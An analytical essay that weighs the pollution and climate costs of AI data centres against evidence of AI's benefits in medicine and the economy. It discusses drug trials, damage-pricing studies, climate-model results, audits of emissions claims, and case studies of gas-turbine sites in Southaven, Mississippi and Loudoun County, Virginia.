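Rentosertib is the best-known drug to come out of an AI system. Insilico Medicine used one set of models to pick a protein to block, TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within five years.

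The company tested it in 71 patients in China, who took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo, according to the trial's 2025 report in *Nature Medicine*. This is encouraging because the disease normally makes lung capacity shrink. But each group had only about 18 people, the ranges around the two averages overlap, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer.

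Some computer-designed drugs have gone further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in phase 3 trials, the large final tests before a company applies for approval. The drug's designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, alongside machine learning, so "AI-designed" describes it only loosely. Both drugs came from specialised tools, which probably needed far less computing than a frontier model.

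Insilico says it took 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule, a stage that often takes three or four years. By the time the drug's results appeared, it had spent about twice as long in human testing and still had to go through phase 3. Long trials are normal. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, the trade group BIO found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from their first human trial to approval. If AI cuts the design stage from four years to one and a half and the trials still take 10.5, the two stages together take 12 years instead of 14.5.

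A higher success rate would help more than faster design. BIO found that only 7.9% of drugs entering human trials reached approval, so doubling that rate would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials. Early evidence on whether AI raises the rate is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the time, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, they passed about 40% of the time, no better than usual.

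### Do the proven benefits need new data centres?

These results make it possible to test the critics' objection that frontier models get the credit for specialised ones.

| Evidence | Model | Closest result to patients' health | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI trial | Specialised | More cancers found, and no more missed | Probably one graphics processor per site |
| Rentosertib trial | Specialised | Better lung capacity after 12 weeks, in a small trial | Probably far below a frontier model's |
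| Penda trial | Frontier (GPT-4o) | Better diagnoses and plans, no proven effect on recovery | $0.04 a patient to run |
| Emergency records, *Science*, April 2026 | Frontier | Diagnoses as good as doctors' or better, on past cases | Not reported |
| MAI-DxO | Frontier (o3 in the preprint) | Correct diagnoses of simulated patients | About $0.15 a case to run |

On this evidence, the critics are right about the results so far. The two trials that measured physical changes in patients or cancer detection both used specialised models. Frontier models have improved what doctors write down and done well on test cases, but nobody has yet shown that they have made patients healthier.

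A specialised model could not necessarily replace a general one. Before AI Consult, Penda used decision trees with no AI in them. Within a year, officers' adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, a far bigger change than any GPT-4o produced. But the trees covered only some common conditions, and someone has to write each one by hand, whereas a general model can comment on almost any complaint. Reading mammograms is a narrow task, but a Nairobi clinic sees malaria, burns and depression in one morning, and a general model may be the only practical kind for it.

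Even so, Penda's need for a general model does little to justify building a larger one. Experts judged 92% of the red alerts they reviewed to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 20% of them, and the experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, a problem that a more capable model would not fix. Korom and colleagues, some of them OpenAI employees, write that the main bottleneck in medical AI is "no longer better models" but putting them to use. Penda also valued speed over the stronger reasoning of slower models, because advice is useless after the patient has left.

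The diagnostic studies support the industry's case somewhat better. In the April 2026 study, the reasoning model often beat both the older GPT-4 and the doctors, and in the MAI-DxO preprint, the weakest models scored 30–50% while o3 reached almost 79%. If those gains carry over to hospitals, they will partly justify larger models.

Medicine accounts for little of AI's current electricity demand. The tools in these studies cost cents per patient to run, and developers had already trained the models. Training is the expensive part, but one model serves programmers, students and hospitals at once, so medical users should bear only a share of that cost. By the same reasoning, if the industry attributes only a small share of its computing to medicine, it can't use medicine to justify all of it.

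### When models do the research

Defenders answer that frontier models now make discoveries themselves, so past medical tools are a poor guide to what more computing will bring. The reply is much stronger than it was a year ago. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how it happened. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of its agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

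These results show that frontier models can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. No model built to read scans could have done that, so the specialised-model objection fails here. The computing was also modest. If each of the 10,000 agents had kept one chip busy, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the Navier–Stokes work would have used 1.2 GWh, about what 116 American households use in a year. Training the model behind the agents would have used much more.

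Mathematical proofs are easier to check than medical treatments. A computer can verify a proof line by line, so an agent can try thousands of ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. No program can yet verify that a molecule will slow lung scarring for five years, so researchers have to give the drug to patients and wait. Better models could still help by choosing better proteins to target, designing safer molecules or planning trials that need fewer patients, and these gains might raise the 7.9% success rate. The mathematical results make this more believable, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

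### What delay costs

If more computing might cure cancer, as Altman suggests, the cost of delay can be written as a formula:

Expected lives lost to delay = lives saved per year × years of delay × probability that more computing brings the result sooner

Breast cancer kills about 700,000 women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Suppose a new drug would prevent one in ten of those deaths, or 70,000 a year, and a large expansion in computing might make it available a year sooner.

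| Probability that the computing brings the drug a year sooner | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7,000 |
| 2% | 1,400 |
| 1% | 700 |
| 0.1% | 70 |

The probability is by far the least certain of the three inputs. US data-centre pollution is projected to cause 1,300 deaths a year, so one year of pollution breaks even at a probability of about 1.9%. If the data centres have to run for five years before the drug is found, the break-even probability is 9.3%.

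The probability is a product of several others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the extra computing finds a good candidate a year earlier than researchers otherwise would. If that candidate has the usual 7.9% chance of getting from its first human trial to approval, the combined probability is 1.6%, just short of break-even for one year of pollution. Someone who believes AI will double the success rate would get 3.2% and consider the expansion worthwhile. Someone who thinks a shortage of trial patients is holding cancer research back might put the first figure at 2%, which nearly eliminates the gain.

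Two further corrections favour the industry. First, more computing could speed up work on many diseases at once, and ten drugs like this one would bring ten times the expected gain. Second, the same data centres are also used to write code and answer emails. If only a tenth of the new computing goes to medical research, it is fair to weigh the drug against a tenth of the pollution, which lowers the break-even probability for one year to about 0.2%. The lives saved would then justify only that tenth, and other benefits would have to justify the rest.

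The formula gives a much smaller expected loss for a single site. Suppose a county makes a developer wait six months while it fits pollution controls, and the site holds one-fiftieth of the new computing. If progress is proportional to computing, the drug arrives about a hundredth of a year later. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss is 70,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 14 lives, and at 0.1% it is less than one. The county can compare that with the illness the controls would prevent over the decades the site may run.

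Delays after research is finished also cause deaths. If a health ministry takes a year longer than necessary to adopt a treatment that already works, patients will almost certainly lose a year of its benefit, and no amount of computing would restore it.

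## Models that set the costs against the gains

Weighing the lives a drug saves against the lives lost to smoke leaves out carbon damage and the hours AI saves at work. To compare all of these, economists usually convert them into money or a share of consumption. Three studies from 2026 do at least part of this for AI, and they seem at first to disagree. One finds that pollution from AI's electricity is small compared with the likely gains, and the other two find that AI could make the world noticeably hotter.

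### The price of one year's pollution

Muller's *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026) estimates the harm done by generating the electricity that American data centres used in 2025. It covers about 2,800 operating sites listed in a commercial database. Like other site-by-site estimates, it calculates each site's electricity use from its capacity. It assumes that 55% of capacity is in use and adds cooling and other overheads. The total is 251 TWh, close to the Öko-Institut's 247 TWh.

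Muller next multiplied each site's electricity use by the average emissions per megawatt-hour in its part of the grid, then priced the carbon dioxide at about $190 a tonne. This price is a social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the worldwide damage that one more tonne will do over the many years it stays in the air.

Air pollution takes longer to price. A model called AP4 estimates how far the power plants' sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot raise the level of fine particles in each county, and how many deaths follow:

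Extra deaths = population × usual death rate × [1 − 1 ÷ e^(β × rise in particles)]

Here β is the strength of the link between particles and deaths, which epidemiologists estimate by following large groups of people for years. A city of a million might have 9,000 deaths in a normal year. If β is 0.0064 and the power plants add 0.05 micrograms of particles to each cubic metre of the city's air, about three more people die each year.

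Muller valued each death at $10 million, the "value of a statistical life" that US regulators had preferred. This value is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they value one statistical life at $10 million.

| Assumptions | Greenhouse gases | Air pollution | Total damage |
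|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $20.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Sites run at 75% of capacity | $27.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Carbon priced at $50 a tonne | $5.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Particles are deadlier (higher β) | $20.0 billion | $10.7 billion | $30.7 billion |

The price of carbon matters most, because greenhouse gases account for four-fifths of the default total. Muller changed one assumption at a time, so the true range is wider than $10–33 billion. If sites ran harder and particles were deadlier than in the default case, the damage would be about $42 billion.

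The carbon cost looks somewhat high for another reason. At $190 a tonne, $20 billion implies emissions of 105 million tonnes, or about 420 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is the world average. American electricity emits about 18% less, so using the American average would lower the total cost to roughly $21 billion.

The default damage is $101 per megawatt-hour, while businesses paid an average of $134 for the electricity. Paying for the damage as well would raise a data centre's power bill by three-quarters. The damage from a single request is negligible. The nurse's discharge letter, at 0.6 Wh, causes about $0.00006 of damage, so it would take more than 16,000 such letters to cause a dollar's worth.

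### A second estimate of the harm to health

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) priced only the harm to health in *Health-Informed Computing*, first titled *The Unpaid Toll*. For 2023, when data centres used 176 TWh, they estimated 433 deaths and $6.7 billion of damage. That is $38 per megawatt-hour, about twice the $18 that Muller attributes to air pollution.

Several choices raise Han and colleagues' figure. They count asthma and other illness as well as deaths, and they include data centres' backup diesel generators, which make up 8% of the total. They also take power-plant emissions from government projections based on the rules in force in May 2018, while Muller uses sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide readings for 2025. But β alone could explain the whole gap, since the higher value in Muller's sensitivity test gives $43 per megawatt-hour.

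Han and colleagues project that data centres will cause $11.7 billion of damage and 705 deaths in 2028 if they grow slowly, and $20.9 billion and about 1,300 deaths if they grow fast. The AI Now Institute's figure of 1,300 deaths a year probably comes from an earlier version of this work. In the fast scenario, American data centres use 580 TWh in 2028, about 330 TWh more than in 2025. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to add only 465 TWh by 2030, so the slow scenario seems more realistic. With 705 deaths instead of 1,300, the cancer drug in the earlier example would break even at a probability of about 1% instead of 1.9%.

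The average American household bore $47 of health damage from data centres in 2023, and households in the worst-affected county bore about seven times as much. The people who suffer most do not always live nearest a data centre. Several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants generate power for data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

Companies could avoid some of the damage to health without doing less computing. Han and colleagues simulated moving work between one technology company's 13 American sites, assuming each could take on 50% more work. Sending the work wherever it did least harm to health cut the damage from $393 million to $290 million a year, and electricity costs and carbon emissions also fell slightly. When they minimised carbon alone, emissions fell by 7% but the damage to health rose by 3%, because some low-carbon grids have their dirtier plants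 upwind of large populations.

### Set against a rise in output

Muller attributes 15% of data-centre electricity to AI, based on a 2025 report, and so puts AI's part of the damage at $3.7 billion. The paper shows what fraction of AI's economic gain this damage would cancel for different sizes of gain, but it doesn't estimate the gain itself. The table below adds two harsher cases.

| What counts as AI | Damage a year | If AI raises GDP by 1% | By 0.5% | By 0.1% |
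|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the 2025 load | $3.7 billion | 1.2% of the gain | 2.4% | 12% |
| 40% of the 2025 load | $9.8 billion | 3.2% | 6.4% | 32% |
| 40% of the 2025 load and every planned site | $30.6 billion | 10% | 20% | 100% |

The 40% share is deliberately high. Joshi cites an estimate of 11–20% worldwide in 2024, although the share has been rising. The planned sites in the bottom row would use another 210 TWh and cause $20.8 billion in damage, but not all of them will be built or serve AI.

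These figures support the industry's argument about totals. Even in the bottom row, AI needs to raise American output by only 0.1% to cover the priced damage, and Acemoglu's sceptical forecast is a 0.66% rise within ten years.

Two things weaken this result. The damage is happening now, while the gain is a forecast that national statistics do not yet show. A rise in GDP is also not all profit, because producing it takes machines, power and staff. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, and the equipment lasts for several years, but the total is many times larger than the pollution damage. If AI raised American output by $154 billion a year, or 0.5%, and cost $120 billion a year to provide, the net gain would be $34 billion. Damage of $9.8 billion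 would then cancel 29% of the net gain, compared with 6% of the gross gain.

### Where the money and the damage go

Data centres in Texas and Virginia cause 30% of the national damage. California earns 37% of the GDP of the data-processing and hosting industry, but its data centres cause only 2% of the damage. Virginia's cause 17% of the damage, and the state earns under 3% of the industry's GDP. In North Dakota the damage is $665 million, which is over five times the industry's GDP in the state ($121 million) and 15 times its pay there.

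Muller's paper assigns damage to the state where the data centre runs, wherever the harm occurs, so North Dakotans do not bear all of the $665 million. Most of that total is damage from carbon emissions, which harm people all over the world and for generations to come. Smoke also drifts, and the largest air-pollution damage on Muller's county map is in big cities such as Houston, Dallas and Chicago, where even a tiny rise in particles reaches millions of people.

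The GDP figures mislead in the other direction. They include the income of firms based in California in that state's total but omit the value to those firms' customers, who may be in Ohio or India. The comparison still shows that a state can host a great deal of polluting computing and earn little from it. A governor who weighs only local gains and local pollution could reject a site that passes Muller's national test or approve one that fails it.

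### What the price leaves out

Muller prices only the emissions of power plants on the grid, which leaves out the gas turbines that developers are increasingly building at data centres. A November study, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state* (2026), reports in its title an air pollution hotspot that crossed state lines. Muller's price also omits diesel generators, noise, water, non-fatal illness, and the mining and manufacture of the chips. Each of these would raise the total, though nobody has priced them all.

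Higher electricity bills are harder to classify. If a data centre pushes up the price households pay, part of the increase goes to power companies, so society as a whole loses less than the rise in bills. The households are still worse off, which makes bills mainly a question of fairness.

Using the grid's average emissions could make the estimate too high or too low. Muller reasons that data centres run day and night, so the plants that run all the time supply most of their power. But the emissions added by one more data centre may differ from that average. If a modern gas plant meets the extra demand, those emissions are roughly 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about what Muller's total already implies. If the demand keeps a coal plant open, they are around 1,000 grams, and the carbon damage alone is $190 per megawatt-hour. If it leads a developer to build a wind farm that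 would not otherwise exist, the damage is close to zero.

### AI inside a climate model

Pricing one year's emissions doesn't show what happens if AI makes the whole economy grow faster. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, by Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang, adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. In DICE, production emits carbon, carbon warms the planet, and warming destroys part of the output:

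Share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

At 3°C of warming the world loses 3.1% of its output, and at 4.5°C it loses 7%. In Ye, Tol and Wang's model, AI raises productivity and automates work. It also emits carbon through computing, cuts emissions elsewhere, and reduces the damage from warming, for instance through better flood warnings. The researchers ran two cases because nobody knows how much AI will add to growth.

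| | DICE without an AI boost | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person in 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | | 21% | 27% |
| Same, with the best carbon tax | | 3.6% | 1.1% |
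| Same, with warming held below 2°C | | 10.6% | 3.0% |

In the middle column, AI's benefits are worth a permanent 7.6% rise in consumption, and climate costs reduce that gain by 1.6 percentage points. With the best carbon tax, which rises from $53 a tonne in 2025 to $291 in 2100, they reduce it by only 0.3 points. Climate policy also makes AI a better investment in the model, because a cooler world has more output for AI to add to. The industry's case is therefore stronger with a carbon tax than without one.

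These percentages depend heavily on how much harm warming does. With the mildest of the three damage formulas that Ye, Tol and Wang tried, climate costs cancel 5% of the gains when AI resembles earlier computing. With the harshest, they cancel 106%, so AI leaves the world slightly worse off. The best carbon tax cuts that 106% to 8%.

The 21% may also overstate AI's own contribution. Warming of 3.5°C instead of 3.4°C raises the loss in 2100 by only about a quarter of a percent of output, far less than 1.6%. Some of the difference comes from warming after 2100, but Ye, Tol and Wang also seem to compare their results with DICE's temperature path under an optimal carbon tax, where warming reaches only 2.6°C. If so, much of the 21% is a loss from weak climate policy that would occur with or without AI.

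The model also treats the world as one household. A farmer's loss in Bangladesh and a shareholder's gain in Seattle go into the same total, so the model can't show whether the gains reach the people who bear the damage.

### Are the computing emissions too large?

In the case where AI resembles earlier computing, the growth it causes adds 12.8 billion tonnes to emissions in 2100, and the computing itself adds 9.9 billion, more than 50 times what all the world's data centres emit now.

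Ye, Tol and Wang start by assuming that AI emitted 220 million tonnes in 2020 from a stock of $0.95 trillion of AI capital, or 0.23 kilograms per dollar. In their model, emissions grow with the capital, while the carbon per dollar falls over time. But the 220 million tonnes comes from estimates for all data centres, including the manufacture of equipment, and AI did only a small part of their work in 2020. Estimates for all data centres today, counting only electricity, are 170 to 190 million tonnes.

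In the model, AI capital reaches $51.5 trillion by 2050. Even if carbon emissions per dollar had fallen by two-thirds by then, computing would emit about 4 billion tonnes a year. The IEA expects all data centres to emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, so emissions would have to rise more than elevenfold over the following 15 years to reach that level.

As a rough estimate, if the starting figure were cut to 15% of 220 million tonnes, computing would add about 1.5 billion tonnes in 2100 instead of 9.9 billion, and the net increase in emissions from AI would fall by about half.

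The change also weakens the paper's claim that AI is very unlikely to offset its own carbon emissions. Ye, Tol and Wang calculate that useful applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 28% to cancel AI's emissions in this case. With the smaller starting figure, a similar calculation gives about 19%. The highest estimate they found in the literature is 24%, so breaking even would be optimistic rather than implausible. If AI causes an industrial revolution, the required cut is about 90% on their original figures, and a smaller starting figure is unlikely to make that achievable.

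### Two kinds of rebound

A rebound effect is the extra use of something, or the extra activity across the economy, that follows when it becomes cheaper or more efficient. It can cancel some or all of the saving. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguish two kinds. Direct rebound is the extra use of AI itself, the pattern Jevons saw with coal. Indirect rebound comes from the money AI saves or earns. A firm that cuts its costs expands, its staff and owners spend more, and the goods and flights they buy use energy.

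John Sterman, a professor at MIT, and Jennifer Turliuk, who runs a consultancy, built both effects into En-ROADS, a public climate simulator. According to MIT Sloan's press release *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the simulator. Cutting the energy AI needs per task by three-quarters barely changes the temperature. But if AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

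This result is fair evidence that efficient chips will not solve the problem, but weaker evidence that AI isn't worth having. Under the DICE formula, going from 3.3°C to 3.6°C raises the loss from 3.8% to 4.5% of output, a small increase compared with an economy that is 25% larger. Rejecting AI on these numbers requires believing that the formula badly understates the damage or that the gain goes to the wrong people. Both positions are reasonable, but the temperature figure alone doesn't establish either.

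Sterman and Turliuk also doubt that AI's inventions will arrive in time. AI's emissions come first, and any savings come only after laboratory work, pilot plants, financing and factories. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, a post about another study, calls the emissions in between a "carbon debt". If AI added 100 million tonnes a year for ten years and then saved the same amount each year for the next ten, the emissions would cancel out after 20 years. But the planet would have been warmer in the meantime, and melted ice sheets do not grow back on that timescale.

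To test a specific invention, Sterman halved the cost of new nuclear power plants in the simulator. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that the climate benefit was negligible, because the new reactors replaced wind and solar farms as well as coal and gas plants. Nuclear power is a hard test for AI because cheap low-carbon electricity already exists. A cheap way to make cement or fertiliser without carbon emissions would displace fewer clean alternatives, so it might help the climate more.

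### How much extra energy does growth take?

The IEA finds a much smaller effect from growth. It estimates that AI-led growth would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Energy demand rises less than output because most of the growth would come in office work and services in rich countries, which use little energy for each dollar they produce. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

Extra energy demand (%) ≈ elasticity × extra output (%)

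Elasticity is the percentage rise in energy use that accompanies a 1% rise in output. If AI makes the economy 5% larger, energy demand rises by 2% at an elasticity of 0.4. If that gain spreads to factories and poorer countries and the elasticity is 0.8, demand rises by 4%. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand far more than AI-led growth does.

Its figure for 2035 doesn't contradict En-ROADS, which models the bigger change of a 25% larger economy over 65 more years. That gives people time to spend the extra income on things that use more energy.

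### Claims that AI will cut emissions

The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030, and would roughly cancel the extra demand from growth. But this is a potential saving, and the estimate assumes that energy companies overcome a shortage of digital skills and poor access to data.

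The Grantham Research Institute, a climate centre in London, published a more optimistic estimate in the journal *npj Climate Action*. *AI could cut more emissions than it creates* (Schonhardt, 2025) reports the study's estimate that better use of AI in transport, energy and food could cut emissions by up to 5.4 billion tonnes a year within a decade. That is about 15 times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. According to the study, these cuts depend on governments steering AI towards those uses and regulating its footprint.

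Ye, Tol and Wang took 3 billion tonnes in 2035 as a middle value because the IEA had earlier estimated 1.4 billion. The gap between 1.4 billion and 5.4 billion shows how uncertain the estimates are, and neither figure separates frontier models from specialised ones.

In autumn 2025 the analyst Joshi sorted 154 claims that AI cuts emissions, taken from eight documents, by the type of AI and the evidence given. The evidence was often thin. Only four claims, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, concerned general-purpose tools such as chatbots. The other 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI.

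| Best evidence given for the claim | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Published academic paper | 26% |
| Company report or website | 29% |
| Media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers | 8% |

Campaigners turned this into a stronger claim. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) called 74% of the industry's claims "unproven". That figure covers every claim outside the 26% that cited a published paper. A claim can be correct without citing one, for example if it rests on a company's own measurement, and published papers can be wrong. Some of the claims also didn't come from the industry, because three of the eight documents were two chapters of an IEA report and the Grantham study.

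The audit is also limited because it counts every claim equally, whether the saving is a thousand tonnes or a billion, and doesn't check the calculations behind the large totals. It classifies chatbots built for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about climate reports, as traditional AI. Developers often build these on large general models, so the 150 may include some frontier AI. Still, the result is so lopsided that a few misclassified claims would hardly change it.

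The audit is most useful where it traces individual claims to their sources. Google had said that AI could cut world emissions by 5–10% by 2030, a figure Joshi traced to a consultancy's 2021 blog post, which drew on the firm's experience with clients.

Google also compared 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2024, linked to its solar-mapping tool, with the 1,000 tonnes emitted by running the tool. According to the footnotes, the 6 million tonnes includes emissions avoided by solar panels that people would have installed anyway. If the tool led to 2% of the installations, it avoided 120,000 tonnes, which is still 120 times what it emitted. The tool therefore looks well worth running, but it analyzes images of roofs and doesn't need a frontier model.

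A full account would also include uses of AI that raise emissions. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's technology was to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that much oil releases nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than the 6 million in Google's solar figure. Some of the oil would replace oil from elsewhere, so the net effect is smaller. Microsoft did not count any of these emissions in its carbon accounts.

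### Why the models disagree

| Study | Extra output assumed | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller | 0.1–1% of US GDP | 2025 | Damage cancels 1–12% of the gain |
| IEA | A range of forecasts | 2035 | 1–4% more energy demand, about 3% possible savings |
| Ye, Tol and Wang, modest case | About 14% per person by 2100 | 2100 | 0.1°C more warming |
| MIT Sloan | 25% of the world economy | 2100 | 0.3°C more warming |
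| Ye, Tol and Wang, industrial-revolution case | Growth of 4.1% a year by 2100 | 2100 | 0.8°C more warming |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much growth each study assumes. The more AI adds to output, the more it warms the planet, so forecasts of the largest benefits also imply the largest emissions. Comparing an optimist's estimate of the gains with a sceptic's estimate of the warming is therefore inconsistent, because the two assume different amounts of growth.

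Muller's total also leaves out the emissions that growth itself causes. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If AI raised output by 0.5% and emissions rose by the same percentage, that would add 25 million tonnes, or about $4.8 billion of damage at $190 a tonne. Adding the $3.7 billion from AI's own electricity brings the damage to $8.5 billion, more than double the figure for electricity alone but still only 5.5% of the gain.

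The models also use different carbon prices. In the modest case of Ye, Tol and Wang, one more tonne emitted in 2025 does $61 of damage under weak policy, about a third of Muller's $190. At their price, ignoring inflation, American data centres would do about $11 billion of damage in 2025 instead of $24.6 billion. Ye, Tol and Wang still reach a gloomier conclusion than Muller because they count far more tonnes.

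Even AP4, the most detailed of these models, estimates only one particle level for each county, so a family living beside a row of gas turbines gets the same estimate as a family 20 miles upwind in the same county.

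## Case studies of places with AI data centres

Studies of single sites can detect harm that does not show up in a county average, and they show how residents, companies and officials responded. They also combine instrument readings, model estimates and claims from lawsuits, which are not equally reliable.

### Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2026 and now calls itself SpaceXAI. It trains Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis, but the main power site is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports that the grid could not supply enough electricity on the company's schedule, so it brought in portable gas turbines. State regulators had determined that portable equipment could run for up to a year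 without an air permit.

xAI's site had 27 gas turbines in February 2026 (Southern Environmental Law Center, *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution*, 2026). In July, regulators' emails showed 59 (Stanciuc, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, 2026), and the state's count reached 69 that month. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

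Neighbours complain of noise as well as exhaust. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines, told Gaffney that they keep her children awake despite the company's $7 million sound wall. She doesn't think her family could afford to move. A Whitehaven resident told the Mississippi Free Press, "You can feel it rattling your eardrums." The Free Press also reports that hundreds of people denounced the company at a public hearing in February.

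Measurements of the pollution are scarce. The University of Tennessee analysis that found spikes in nitrogen dioxide concerned xAI's earlier site in Memphis, not Southaven. Plaintiffs in the Southaven lawsuit allege that the site emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, but these figures are legal claims rather than measured emissions.

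The only dollar estimate of harm to health is for the 41 permanent turbines that the company wants to install in place of the temporary ones. EmPower Analytics Group, a consultancy that the law center hired, used modelling to estimate that they would cause $30–44 million in damage a year and raise particle levels by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some communities. Michael Cork, who led the study, says the air there is already near or above federal limits, so the turbines would add to an existing problem.

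The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, puts the capacity of those 41 turbines at about 1,200 megawatts, which makes the modelled damage $25,000–37,000 per megawatt each year. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can bring in $10–12 million per megawatt each year. That is revenue, not profit, and the damage estimate leaves out noise and carbon, but a company earning that much could afford to do far more for its neighbours. Logsdon paid $79,000 for her house about 11 years ago, roughly three days' revenue from one megawatt. The potential revenue also explains why the company didn't wait for the grid, since a year's delay on 1,200 megawatts would cost it $12–14 billion.

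The NAACP filed its lawsuit in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue alleged polluters. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it had no power to end the lawsuit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

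On 30 October Brown also refused the company's own request to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Her ruling weakens the case for running portable turbines without permits, but she has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

In July, SpaceXAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines, which it says will take a year (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). By the end of August, it said it had shut down 11 (Bennett 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The company is also expanding the development, which should eventually include six data centres and create 100 jobs, or about 17 per centre (Harress 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Data-centre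 projects in Mississippi also receive tax incentives, some lasting decades.

### A gas-powered data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia

The data-centre company Vantage runs a site called VA2 in Sterling, in a county with one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. According to Cleanview, eight gas turbines with a total capacity of 132 megawatts have been the site's main power source since April 2024. The site also has 51 diesel generators, mostly for emergencies. Other data centres in the county take their power from the grid, but together they keep more than 4,000 backup diesel generators, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Join Us for a Q&A*.

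The Council, a conservation group, commissioned Cork and Dominici (2026) to write *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*. Both researchers work at Harvard but wrote the paper through EmPower, which they founded. They estimated that the site would cause 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths and $53–99 million of health damage a year if it emitted as much as its permit allows.

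### How a model turns exhaust into expected deaths

Cork and Dominici started with the permit's annual limits, including 56.5 tons of fine particles and 95 tons of nitrogen oxides. They treated the whole site as one chimney 50 feet high, with exhaust leaving at about 410°C and 21 metres per second. Hotter, faster exhaust rises higher before it spreads.

A dispersion model called InMAP then used long-term weather, terrain and chemistry to estimate where the pollution would go. It tracks both the particles that leave the chimney and those that form downwind when gases such as nitrogen oxides react in the air. It then maps how much the pollution would raise the annual average particle level in each place. The expected deaths come from much the same formula as in Muller's national study, with a β of 0.0073.

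That value comes from a study of older Americans, in which death rates were 7.3% higher for every 10 extra micrograms per cubic metre. The usual death rate is the national rate of 923 per 100,000 people.

| Place | Population | Rise in particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Extra deaths a year | Added risk for an average resident, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling | 31,100 | 0.137 | 0.3 | 1 in 110,000 |
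| Fairfax County | 1,145,400 | 0.026 | 2.0 | 1 in 570,000 |

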